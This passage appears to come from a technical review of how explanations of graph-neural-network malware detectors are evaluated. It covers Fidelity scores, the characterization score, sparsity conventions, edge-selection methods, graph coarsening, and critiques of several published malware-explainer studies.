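$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{-} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(S_i) = \hat{y}(G_i)\big]$$

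Here $N$ is the number of files, $G_i$ is the graph of file $i$, $S_i$ is its explanation subgraph and $G_i \setminus S_i$ is the complement. The classifier's label for a graph is $\hat{y}$, and $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they differ. If removing the explanation subgraph changes the label of 120 out of 200 files, Fidelity+ is 0.6. If keeping only that subgraph changes the label of 20 of the 200, Fidelity- is 0.1. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity-.

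The probability version records how far the classifier's confidence falls:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}_{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p_i(G_i) - p_i(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}_{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p_i(G_i) - p_i(S_i)\big)$$

In these formulas, $p_i$ is the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted for file $i$. If removing the explanation lowers the malware probability from 0.98 to 0.60, the file adds 0.38 to the probability sum but nothing to the label sum, because the label is still "malicious". A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 adds 0.04 to the probability sum but 1 to the label sum, because the label changes.

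Yuan and colleagues' survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the probability version more sensitive. Higgins and colleagues chose the label version because their task is classification, not regression, but this is a weak reason because their classifier also outputs probabilities. A better reason is that the label usually decides whether an analyst gets an alert.

The probability can also rise when part of the graph is removed. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on graphs built from tweets, SubgraphX had a Fidelity- of −0.11 when it kept 30% of the graph, so the classifier's probability was on average higher for the fragment than for the whole graph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives a version of the score that uses absolute values, so rises and falls don't cancel out. If the probability rises by 0.1 for half the files and falls by 0.1 for the other half, the signed score is 0 and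 the absolute score is 0.1.

It is not always clear which version a paper uses. In the consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues write both scores as differences in the output of the trained network, $f$, without specifying whether that output is a label or a probability. Their mixture-of-experts study uses the label version, so Fidelity values from the two studies may not be comparable.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reverses the usual meanings of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. It describes Fidelity+ as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, and Fidelity- as the impact of removing important nodes.

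### Explainer accuracy

Explainer accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when it receives only the explanation subgraphs:

$$\mathrm{Explainer\ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(S_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the file's true label, whereas in Fidelity- it is the classifier's original prediction. Shokouhinejad and colleagues want this accuracy to be close to the classifier's accuracy on complete graphs.

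A subgraph can improve explainer accuracy when it changes the classifier's wrong label to the right one. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 files correctly. The explanation subgraphs reproduce its label for 85 of those 95 files and for 2 of the 5 it got wrong. Fidelity- is 0.13 because 13 of the 100 labels changed. Explainer accuracy is 88% because the subgraphs get the right label for those 85 files and for 3 that the classifier got wrong.

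Explainer accuracy also depends on the mix of files in the test set. In the consistency study, 2,146 of the 2,656 files (about 81%) are malware. On a test set with the same mix, a classifier that called every fragment malicious would have an explainer accuracy of about 81%, whichever edges the explainer picked.

### The characterization score

Amara, Ying and colleagues combined the two Fidelity scores in *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing GNN explainers. Their characterization score is the weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and one minus Fidelity-:

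$$\mathrm{Char} = \frac{w_{+} + w_{-}}{\dfrac{w_{+}}{\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}} + \dfrac{w_{-}}{1 - \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the formula takes the simpler form in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022):

$$\mathrm{Char} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} \times (1 - \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-})}{\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} + (1 - \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-})}$$

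If Fidelity+ is 0.6 and Fidelity- is 0.1, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and (1 - Fidelity-) is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72$. If both scores are 0.05, it is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 / 1 = 0.095$. An ordinary average would give 0.75 and 0.50, but a harmonic mean stays low if either of its inputs is low.

| Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Characterization score | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
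| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 | Removal changed 60% of labels, and the subgraph alone preserved 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 | The subgraph alone preserved 95% of labels, but removing it changed only 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | Removal changed 95% of labels, but the subgraph alone preserved only 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Removal changed hardly any labels, and the subgraph alone preserved hardly any |

The explanations in the second row are sufficient but rarely necessary, as expected for a classifier with redundant evidence, such as the earlier one that reacts to either encryption or password theft. So a score of 0.095 does not prove that the explainer picked the wrong edges. The third row has the same score for the opposite reason, because the classifier needs those edges along with others that the explanation left out. The characterization score alone does not distinguish these two cases.

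Changing the weights does little to raise an explanation's score when one part is very low. Reducing $w_+$ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the score in the second row only to 0.21.

Based on the experiments in *GraphFramEx*, Higgins and colleagues treat 0.6 as a good score, because a Fidelity+ near 1 is much harder to achieve than a Fidelity- near 0. Even with a perfect Fidelity- of 0, removal must change about 43% of the labels to give a score of 0.6.

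The score also combines averages over many files, so it may not describe any individual explanation. If half the explanations are necessary but not sufficient, and the other half are sufficient but not necessary, then Fidelity+, Fidelity- and the characterization score are all 0.5. The values are the same if half the explanations have both properties and the rest have neither.

### The area under the curve

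Each of these scores applies to one share of edges. To summarise a whole curve, researchers can compute the area under it. If $Q_j$ is the score at share $k_j$, and the shares run from $k_1$ to $k_n$, the area is approximately

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{k_n - k_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} (k_{j+1} - k_j)\,\frac{Q_j + Q_{j+1}}{2}$$

Dividing the area by $k_n - k_1$ gives the average score. If one explainer's characterization score falls in a straight line from 0.7 at a 5% share to 0.3 at 95%, and another's rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over the same range, both average 0.5. The first explainer is far better for an analyst, who has time to read 5% of a program but not 95%.

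### Two opposite meanings of "sparsity"

In both studies by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, "sparsity" means the share of edges kept. Yuan and colleagues' survey uses the opposite sense:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

Here $|m_i|$ is the number of edges or other features in the explanation and $|M_i|$ is the number in the whole graph, so sparsity is the share left out. *Zorro* (2021) follows the same convention and labels an explanation that keeps the top 30% of entries "S-0.7". For a program with 15,200 edges, the two meanings give very different explanations:

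| Reported sparsity | Edges kept, if sparsity is the share kept | Edges kept, if sparsity is the share left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 760 | 14,440 |
| 70% | 10,640 | 4,560 |
| 95% | 14,440 | 760 |

Some papers define sparsity inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues describe it as the fraction of features selected, which contradicts their formula. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as the fraction of edges outside the explanation but gives the formula $1 - |E|/|S|$, where $E$ is the set of all edges and $S$ is the explanation. For a 10-edge explanation of a 100-edge graph, the description gives 0.9 and the formula gives −9.

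A plot of Fidelity- usually shows which meaning applies. The score is 0 when the explanation is the whole graph, so the end of the curve near 0 is normally the end where nearly all edges remain.

### Comparing explainers at the same size

Removing more of a program generally makes its label more likely to change, so a larger explanation tends to score better on Fidelity+. It also tends to score better on Fidelity-, because it keeps more of the original graph. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity.

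*PowerGraph* (2024), a power-grid benchmark, lists three methods from *GraphFramEx* for reducing the number of edges in an explanation. Researchers can keep a fixed share of edges, a fixed number of edges, or every edge whose score exceeds a threshold. A threshold makes explainers hard to compare because they score edges on different scales. For instance, GNNExplainer's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, while a saliency score can be any non-negative number.

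Higgins and colleagues set the subgraph's size by blocks instead, adding top-ranked edges until it contains 10% of the program's blocks. The PMML malware programs average 14,200 blocks and 24,000 edges, so for a program of that size the subgraph must contain 1,420 blocks. Reaching that number takes 710 edges (3% of the total) if no two selected edges share a block, and at least 1,419 (about 6%) if the edges form one connected piece. A result at 10% of blocks is therefore not comparable with a result at 10% of edges.

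Even at equal sizes, a score needs a baseline. Yuan and colleagues ran the same test with random edge scores. On a set of artificial graphs called BA-2Motifs, with 30% of each graph removed, GNNExplainer had a Fidelity+ of 0.50, compared with 0.49 for random scores. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that Fidelity+ does not fall steadily as explanations get worse, so beating the random baseline does not prove that an explanation is good.

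### Top-edge selection and greedy edge-wise composition

A ranking does not fully determine the explanation subgraph. The usual method, top-edge selection (TES), works as follows for a target of $k$ edges:

1. Sort all edges by score.
2. Take the first $k$.
3. Add the blocks that these edges connect.

The selected edges may be scattered across the program, leaving the classifier with many small fragments. Shokouhinejad and colleagues object that the classifier learned from CFGs that are usually in one piece and may perform badly on fragments. Their alternative, greedy edge-wise composition (GEC), grows the subgraph outwards from the top edge:

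1. Take the edge with the highest score and add its two blocks to the subgraph.
2. Among the remaining edges that touch a block in the subgraph, take the one with the highest score.
3. Add that edge, and its other block if the subgraph does not yet include it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subgraph has $k$ edges.

A small program with five blocks in a row is enough to separate the two methods. Suppose an explainer gives these scores to its four edges:

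$$A \xrightarrow{\;0.9\;} B \xrightarrow{\;0.3\;} C \xrightarrow{\;0.2\;} D \xrightarrow{\;0.8\;} E$$

| Edges to keep | TES | GEC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→B | A→B |
| 2 | A→B, D→E | A→B, B→C |
| 3 | A→B, D→E, B→C | A→B, B→C, C→D |
| 4 | All | All |

GEC picks the second-highest edge last, because it can reach D→E only through the two low-scored edges in between.

This can change both Fidelity scores. Suppose the classifier outputs "malicious" if it receives the message on either A→B or D→E, and the test keeps or removes two edges. Removing the TES subgraph takes away both messages and changes the label. Removing the GEC subgraph leaves D→E in place, so the label stays the same and the file adds nothing to Fidelity+. If the classifier instead outputs "malicious" only when it receives both messages, keeping only the TES subgraph reproduces the label and keeping only the GEC subgraph does not,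 which makes Fidelity- worse for GEC.

In this example TES does better on both counts, but the example assumes that the classifier handles fragments as well as it handles whole programs. In the malware tests, GEC gave higher explainer accuracy. That result depends on both the edge scores and the extraction method, so it does not show that the extra edges GEC includes were important to the classifier.

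GEC guarantees only that each subgraph is in one piece if edge direction is ignored. Shokouhinejad and colleagues call these subgraphs strongly connected, but in graph theory that would mean control could pass from every block to every other, and the subgraph A→B→C has no path back to A.

### What happens to blocks that lose all their edges

If a test on the same five-block program removes A→B and D→E, the edges in the TES explanation, blocks A and E have no edges left. The result then depends on whether the test keeps those two blocks in the graph.

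Researchers handle removal differently. *FlowX* (2022) sets the removed edges to zero and keeps the blocks unchanged. Higgins and colleagues build both the explanation and the complement from edges, so a block without edges disappears. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, converts an edge explanation into the nodes that its edges connect. It then replaces those nodes' vectors with zeros, because deleting the nodes would change the graph's structure.

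| How the test removes A→B and D→E | Blocks whose instructions remain | Edges that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Set the two edges to zero | A, B, C, D, E | B→C, C→D |
| Drop blocks without edges | B, C, D | B→C, C→D |
| Set the vectors of the connected blocks to zero | C | All four |

Removing the same explanation therefore leaves the classifier with the instructions of five blocks, three blocks or one, depending on the treatment. If the label depends on the instructions in A, the treatment in the top row keeps them and the other two delete them. With Higgins and colleagues' method, B and D appear in both the explanation and the complement, so removing even a perfect explanation may not change the label.

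Dropping blocks also affects the test that keeps only the explanation. Suppose a program has 100 blocks and the readout averages their vectors. One suspicious block has the value 10 in some position, and every other block has 0 there. Ignoring message passing, the average for the complete program is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 if the test removes only edges. But if the test keeps only the blocks in the explanation, and these are the suspicious block and four others, the average rises to 2 because the other 95 zeros are no longer counted. The explanation may then look sufficient largely because dropping blocks made the suspicious signal 20 times stronger.

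### Empty graphs

When a test keeps a small share of a small graph's edges, the number kept can round down to zero, as with 5% of 9 edges. If blocks without edges are also removed, the graph is empty. An average over its blocks is then undefined, while a sum is zero and makes the prediction $\mathrm{softmax}(b_c)$, which is the same for every file because it depends only on constants learned in training.

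The problem affects Higgins and colleagues because they merge blocks before explaining the graph. At their strongest setting, which removes 99.9% of the blocks, a program with 14,200 blocks shrinks to about 14, and 10% of those is fewer than the two blocks that an edge normally joins. When the quota is too small, they instead set the number of edges to the logarithm of the number of blocks, with a minimum of one. This avoids an empty explanation, but explanations of very small graphs can then cover more than 10% of the blocks.

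### Whether misclassified files count

Higgins and colleagues count only files that the classifier labels correctly, although the Fidelity formulas also work for wrong predictions. They follow a distinction in *GraphFramEx* between explaining a phenomenon, such as what makes a program malicious, and explaining a model's behaviour. Leaving out wrong predictions makes sense when the goal is to explain the phenomenon, because they are poor evidence about malware.

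Fidelity+ can vary considerably depending on which files are counted and how the change is measured. Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 files correctly, and removing the explanation changes the labels of 90 correctly classified files and 18 misclassified ones. Counting only the correctly classified files gives a Fidelity+ of 90/180, or 0.50. Counting all files gives 108/200, or 0.54. If Fidelity+ is instead measured as the fall in accuracy against the true labels, the 18 corrected mistakes are subtracted, giving (90 − 18)/200, or 0.36.

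If an explanation is meant to account for the model's behaviour, the test should include samples the model misclassifies. False alarms are among the cases where an analyst most needs to know what the classifier reacted to, and a test limited to correct predictions provides no evidence about how well the explainer handles them.

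## What have the tests found on malware graphs?

Largely the same explainers do best across the published malware tests. Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients score above PGExplainer, and GNNExplainer usually comes last or close to it. It is harder to tell how good the best explanations are, because some researchers never removed the explanation to see whether the label changed, and the most detailed malware studies give no scores for randomly chosen edges.

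### Early results

Herath and colleagues published an early test in 2022, when they introduced CFGExplainer. They used 1,056 graphs, divided equally among their classifier's twelve classes. The classifier is a GCN that takes 12 counts for each block as input, such as the number of arithmetic instructions. It labels 98% of complete graphs correctly. They then gave it only the top-ranked blocks and measured its accuracy again.

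| Explainer | Accuracy with top 10% of blocks | Accuracy with top 20% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% | 0.80 |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.51 |
| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% | 0.48 |
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% | 0.49 |

With twelve classes of equal size, a classifier that gave every fragment the same label would be right 8.3% of the time. The tested classifier was barely more accurate than this on GNNExplainer's top 10% of blocks. It was far more accurate on CFGExplainer's blocks, but its accuracy on the top 20% was still 27 percentage points lower than on complete graphs. Accuracy on that 20% also varied between families, with 96% for Swizzor and 45% for Sdbot.

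SubgraphX's published accuracy of 66.7% on the Vundo family with 10% of the blocks looks like a misprint. Its accuracy with 20% of the blocks is only 16.7%. The 66.7% would also beat CFGExplainer's 53.3%, yet Herath and colleagues write that CFGExplainer matched or beat its rivals on every family. If the correct value is 6.67%, SubgraphX's average accuracy with 10% of the blocks drops from 15.9% to 10.9%.

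Herath and colleagues tested only sufficiency. They did not remove the top-ranked blocks and classify what was left, and they did not test random blocks or gradient methods. The classifier's exact input is also unclear. Their published algorithm deletes a removed block's edges but leaves its 12 counts in the input. If they ran the test the same way, those counts could still affect the label, because a GCN normally includes a block's own counts when it computes the sum for that block.

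Also in 2022, Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues compared explainers on CFGs from a real malware dataset (*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis*). They found that gradient methods needed less computation than perturbation methods (which include GNNExplainer) and did better on measures such as Fidelity.

A year earlier, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, had included the random comparison that the malware studies lack. They worked on a related problem, finding security flaws in source code, using graphs that combine a program's syntax, control flow and data flow. They removed the top-ranked nodes, from 1% to 75% of the graph, and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. The table gives the area under the curve of this drop for some of their twelve explainers, so higher is better.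 Devign, ReVeal and Vulas are the three cases they studied, each with its own code and classifier.

| Explainer | Devign | ReVeal | Vulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Class activation maps | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Saliency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

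Class activation maps score a node by multiplying its final vector by the weights that connect it to the label. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Of the twelve explainers, only class activation maps beat random scores on ReVeal, but they did worse than random on Vulas. A different explainer did best in each case. The Devign results are weak evidence because that classifier was right only 56% of the time.

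Ganz and colleagues also found that many explainers assigned most of the importance to the root nodes at the top of the syntax tree. When they removed those nodes, accuracy fell by only 8% on Vulas and 5% on ReVeal, and did not fall on Devign. They took this as a hint that the emphasis on root nodes was misleading and came from the explainers, not the classifiers.

Source code graphs differ from malware CFGs, so these results may not apply to malware. But they show that a published explainer can perform worse than random scores, so the lack of that comparison in the malware studies is a serious gap.

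### Gradient methods lead on malware CFGs

In their consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues compared five explainers on a larger set of Windows programs. They used 1,117 malware samples from BODMAS, 1,029 from PMML and 510 benign programs from DikeDataset. Their GCN was 94.74% accurate on complete graphs.

Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency had the highest explainer accuracy in the study's published curves, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. The order was the same whether the researchers took the top edges directly (TES) or grew one connected subgraph (GEC). With GEC, the gradient methods also had the highest Fidelity+ and the lowest Fidelity-, so they led on necessity as well as sufficiency. The researchers reported no Fidelity results for TES.

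GEC gave higher explainer accuracy than TES for all five methods. GNNExplainer gained the most, and its accuracy nearly doubled whenever the explanation kept less than 90% of the edges. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, GNNExplainer's accuracy with TES in those cases cannot have been much above 50%, far below the 81% that calling every file malicious would give.

That accuracy is surprisingly low for an explanation that keeps, say, 80% of the program's edges. Lost evidence seems an unlikely cause when so much of the program remains. The classifier may instead have reacted to the broken-up shape of the graph, in which case the test itself partly caused the low accuracy.

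### RankFusion

Shokouhinejad and colleagues then combined their two best explainers, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, in a method called RankFusion. It uses ranks instead of raw scores, and works as follows for a graph with $n$ edges:

1. Rank all the edges once with each explainer.
2. For each edge, calculate the difference between its two ranks.
3. If the difference is less than $T$% of $n$, where $T$ is a preset threshold, give the edge the maximum of the two ranks.
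4. If the difference is larger, use the rank from whichever explainer has the higher explainer accuracy at the share of edges under test.
5. Keep the edges with the highest combined values.

The last step keeps the right edges only if the most important edge has the largest number. In that case, the maximum in step 3 is the more favourable of the two ranks.

Suppose a program has 24,000 edges and $T$ is 10, so the threshold is 2,400 places. Guided backpropagation ranks an edge 700th and Integrated Gradients ranks it 3,000th. The difference is 2,300 places, so RankFusion treats the two explainers as agreeing and ranks the edge 700th. A 5% explanation contains 1,200 edges, so this edge could be included. If Integrated Gradients had ranked it 10,000th, RankFusion would have used the more accurate explainer's rank.

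RankFusion had higher explainer accuracy than either of its components at every size, although its lead over Integrated Gradients was modest. The evaluation is partly circular because RankFusion uses explainer accuracy to choose between the explainers, and the researchers then judged the result by the same measure. They do not describe using separate files for the two steps.

The circularity does not fully explain RankFusion's lead, because copying the more accurate explainer at each size would only produce a tie. RankFusion differs from that explainer only on edges that both explainers ranked similarly, so the gain must come from merging those ranks. The gain could still be a result of tuning if the researchers chose $T$ by its effect on the same files.

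A larger problem is that merging ranks might add edges that make a fragment easier to label correctly, even if the classifier did not depend on them in the complete program. Shokouhinejad and colleagues report no Fidelity+ or Fidelity- for RankFusion, so there is some evidence that it produces recognisable fragments, but not that it explains the classifier more faithfully.

### How often removal changes the label

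Higgins and colleagues give figures for both halves of the test. Their data was 45% benign programs from DikeDataset and 55% malware from PMML. Their recall figures fit a test set of 64 benign and 78 malicious files. The GCN labelled 90.1% of the test files correctly, which would be 128 of the 142.

The researchers ran Integrated Gradients on the correctly labelled files, with TES explanations that covered 10% of the blocks. Removing the explanation changed the label for about 62% of the files (a Fidelity+ of 0.621), and the explanation alone preserved it for about 89% (a Fidelity- of 0.106). The characterization score was 0.724, above the 0.6 that they consider good.

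These results are encouraging for such a small part of each program, but Higgins and colleagues do not report how many labels change when a random tenth of the blocks is removed. Their scores therefore support Integrated Gradients less firmly than they seem to. If random removal changed half the labels, 62% would be a small improvement over chance, but if it changed only 5%, 62% would be strong evidence for the ranking.

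The test set also has only 128 files, so a Fidelity+ of 0.621 has a margin of error of about 0.08 in either direction.

The explanations scored much worse on malware, which analysts most need to understand, than on benign programs. The characterization score was 0.587 for malware and 0.805 for benign programs, and benign programs also scored higher in every version of the experiment that shrank the graphs by up to 75%. The researchers leave the cause to future work. They do not report Fidelity+ and Fidelity- by class, so it is unclear whether the malware explanations were less necessary, less sufficient or both.

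In an appendix, Higgins and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with guided backpropagation and saliency. Integrated Gradients usually did best and saliency worst, although saliency sometimes came first on shrunken graphs. They left out GNNExplainer and PGExplainer because both methods had done poorly in the consistency study.

### Shrinking the graph before explaining it

Large graphs are slow to classify and explain, so some researchers shrink them first. Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques*, tested several ways of doing this before training the classifier. They used 2,313 malware samples and 520 benign programs from the same three collections as the consistency study, but extracted the graphs by static analysis. They built two graphs for each program, a CFG and a function call graph,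 whose nodes are whole functions and whose edges are calls.

The paper's own method, Leaf Prune, removes every node with at most one edge. Averaged over both types of graph, accuracy was 95.4% with Leaf Prune and 94.5% with no reduction. K-core, which keeps removing nodes until every remaining node has at least $k$ neighbours, reduced average accuracy to 88.9%. At its strongest setting, K-core removed almost everything from the function call graphs.

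A reduction that helps the classifier can still remove code that an analyst would want to see. In the simplified ransomware graph described earlier, the block that displays the ransom note has only one edge, from the block that checks for remaining files. Leaf Prune would delete the ransom-note block but keep the encryption block, which has two edges. A classifier trained on the pruned graph never receives the ransom-note block, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of that classifier cannot include it.

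Mohammadian and colleagues explained their classifiers with GNNExplainer and measured explainer accuracy. With the top 10% of edges, accuracy started at 92% for function call graphs. For control flow graphs, it was as low as 75% after Walk Index Sparsification, a reduction that removes edges between poorly connected nodes, and it fell further when the explanation grew to 20% of the edges. Calling every file malicious would give about 82% accuracy on this mix of files, so the 75% is weak evidence that GNNExplainer found the important edges.

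Mohammadian and colleagues suggest that function call graphs may have done better because of their structure. Their experiment cannot settle this, because the nodes' contents also differed. The function call graphs contained function names encoded by a language model, while the control flow graphs contained assembly instructions. The researchers did not remove the explanations from the graphs to test whether they were necessary for the predictions, and they tried no other explainer.

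Higgins and colleagues used coarsening, which merges connected blocks into supernodes. A supernode's vector is the sum of its blocks' vectors, and the software records which blocks each supernode contains, so an analyst can trace an explanation back to the original code. One method they tried, Variation Edges, merges neighbouring nodes while changing the graph's overall structure as little as possible. The other, Kron reduction, treats the graph like an electrical network and preserves the effective resistance between the nodes it keeps.

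| Graph | Nodes left | Classifier accuracy | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CFG | 100% | 90.1% | 0.621 | 0.106 | 0.724 |
| Kron | 75% | 88.0% | 0.675 | 0.083 | 0.770 |
| Kron | 50% | 88.0% | 0.586 | 0.066 | 0.707 |
| Kron | 25% | 89.4% | 0.509 | 0.123 | 0.634 |
| Variation Edges | 75% | 89.4% | 0.594 | 0.153 | 0.692 |
| Variation Edges | 50% | 90.1% | 0.567 | 0.106 | 0.684 |
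| Variation Edges | 25% | 92.3% | 0.576 | 0.154 | 0.675 |
| Variation Edges | 0.1% | 81.0% | 0.471 | 0.455 | 0.501 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that mild coarsening can improve both detection and explanation, but the evidence is weak. The best accuracy, 92.3%, beats the original CFG's 90.1% by only three files in a test set of 142. The best Fidelity+, 0.675, is within the margin of error of the original's 0.621. Each result also comes from a separately trained classifier, so differences in training could explain some of the variation.

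The decline at stronger settings is more convincing because it has a clear cause. When coarsening merges an important block with unimportant ones, an explainer can no longer rank them separately. With 0.1% of the nodes left, the characterization score for malware fell to 0, which means that removing the explanation never changed a malware label, or that the explanation alone never preserved one.

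### From blocks to instructions, and the lambda score

To explain single instructions, Higgins and colleagues expanded the highlighted part of each program into an assembly flow graph. They then trained a second GNN on these graphs and explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, again selecting 10% of the nodes. Without coarsening, the two levels compare as follows:

| | Block-level model | Instruction-level model |
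|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| Fidelity+ | 0.621 | 0.046 |
| Fidelity- | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Characterization score | 0.724 | 0.087 |
| Characterization score, benign | 0.805 | 0.029 |
| Characterization score, malware | 0.587 | 0.133 |

At the instruction level, keeping only the 10% of instructions selected by the explanation preserved the label for 97% of the files, but removing them changed the label for fewer than 5%. The classifier may have found enough evidence in the other 90%. Or the ranking may have been poor, and almost any tenth of the instructions would have preserved the label. Repeating the test with random instructions could help separate these possibilities.

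The instruction scores also apply only to the second model. The first model received each block as a sum of 1,103-position instruction vectors, while the second received single instructions, each reduced to a 201-position code for part of its opcode. Higgins and colleagues trained the second model separately, and it could have learned to use different evidence. If it relies on an instruction that decrypts data, the first model may still have labelled the program malicious for another reason.

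To judge the two levels together, the researchers propose the lambda score:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{Char}_{\mathrm{block}} - \mathrm{Char}_{\mathrm{instruction}}$$

In the study, a higher lambda is considered better and a negative one especially unacceptable. Without coarsening, lambda is $0.724 - 0.087 = 0.637$. The highest value is 0.713, for Kron reduction with 75% of the nodes left.

They argue that a good block-level explanation is already both necessary and sufficient, so finding that a small part of it is also necessary and sufficient would contradict the first result. They therefore take a low score at the second level as confirmation of the first explanation.

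The block-level explanation contains 10% of the blocks because the researchers fixed that size in advance, so its size is consistent with a classifier that relies on a single block. If the classifier does rely on one block, the explanation contains that block and many others that fill the quota. The block is then necessary and sufficient both within the explanation and in the complete program, and an instruction-level explanation that finds it deserves a high score.

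Lambda penalises exactly that result. If the block-level score stays at 0.724, then lambda changes with the quality of the instruction-level explanation like this:

| Instruction-level explanation | Characterization score | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Its removal never changes a label | 0 | 0.724 |
| The published result | 0.087 | 0.637 |
| As good as the block-level explanation | 0.724 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1 | −0.276 |

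The worst possible instruction-level explanation therefore gets the best lambda, even though the method's purpose is to produce instruction-level explanations. A high lambda does require a good block-level score, but the block-level characterization score already shows that. Lambda also subtracts scores from two different classifiers, so the difference may have nothing to do with the explanations.

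Higgins and colleagues add a beta score, meant to measure whether an explanation can identify single instructions. A graph passes if its nodes' vectors contain only 0s and 1s. Every control flow graph (CFG) fails because each block's vector is a sum over its instructions, and every instruction graph passes. Both results follow from how the researchers built the vectors, so beta does not measure whether an explanation found the right instruction.

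### How far the studies can be compared

Five of the studies differ as follows. "Kept" and "removed" refer to the top-ranked part of the graph.

| Study | Data | Explainers | Kept? | Removed? | Random comparison? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | Three collections of source code, not malware | Twelve | No | Yes | Yes | The best explainer differed each time, and many lost to random scores |
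| Herath and colleagues | 1,056 CFGs in 12 classes | CFGExplainer and three others | Yes | No | No | CFGExplainer's top 20% of blocks gave 70.6% accuracy |
| Mohammadian and colleagues | 2,833 programs, as CFGs and function call graphs | GNNExplainer | Yes | No | No | Accuracy started at 92% for function call graphs and fell to 75% or lower for CFGs |
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues | 2,656 CFGs in 2 classes | Five, plus RankFusion | Yes | Yes | No | Gradient methods led and GNNExplainer came last |
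| Higgins and colleagues | CFGs in 2 classes, with about 142 in the test set | Mainly Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | No | Fidelity+ was 0.621 and Fidelity- was 0.106 |

The classifiers' accuracies are not directly comparable. CFGExplainer's 70.6% was measured on twelve equally common classes, whereas GNNExplainer's 75% in the study by Mohammadian and colleagues was measured on two classes, one of which made up 82% of the files.

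The studies that agree on gradient methods are also not all independent. The last three in the table come from the same research group and use the same collections. In all three, the benign programs come from DikeDataset and the malware from other collections. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the collections apart, and an explainer that correctly identified how it did so would get good Fidelity scores.

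It is also unclear whether CFGExplainer is better than the gradient methods, because Herath and colleagues did not test gradient methods and Shokouhinejad and colleagues did not test CFGExplainer. Researchers could compare them by running both on the same trained classifier, keeping and removing the same number of blocks, and including random blocks as a baseline.

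## Does a changed prediction show that the model used those edges?

When Higgins and colleagues removed the explanation from each program's graph, the classifier's label changed for about 62% of the files. Concluding that the classifier had relied on the removed code requires assuming that it treats a program with a piece missing the same way as a complete program. Experiments on other kinds of graphs show that this assumption often fails.

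### Fragments are unlike the graphs the classifier learned from

Keeping only the selected edges, or removing them, produces graphs unlike any in the training data. A classifier that makes few mistakes on complete programs may still label these graphs erratically. If the label changes, the cause may be that the classifier lost edges it relied on, or that the remaining graph has an unusual structure.

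The GCN formula shows how much a fragment can differ from a complete program. Suppose a test keeps a single edge in some part of a program and drops every block without an edge. If edges are two-way, the two remaining blocks each have degree 2, so each block's new vector is half its own content and half the other's. The two blocks therefore have identical vectors after the first layer and stay identical through the next two. In a complete program, most blocks have different neighbours and end up with different vectors. A TES explanation, which takes the top-ranked edges wherever they are, can consist of hundreds of these isolated pairs.

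*GInX-Eval* separates the two possible causes with artificial graphs whose label depends only on whether they contain a house-shaped or a grid-shaped pattern. The researchers removed the edges outside the pattern first. The label did not depend on these edges, but the network's accuracy still fell. Accuracy did not fall when they gave the network some extra training on the cut-down graphs before testing it, so the original drop came from the graphs being unlike those it had been trained on. They saw the same result on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations.

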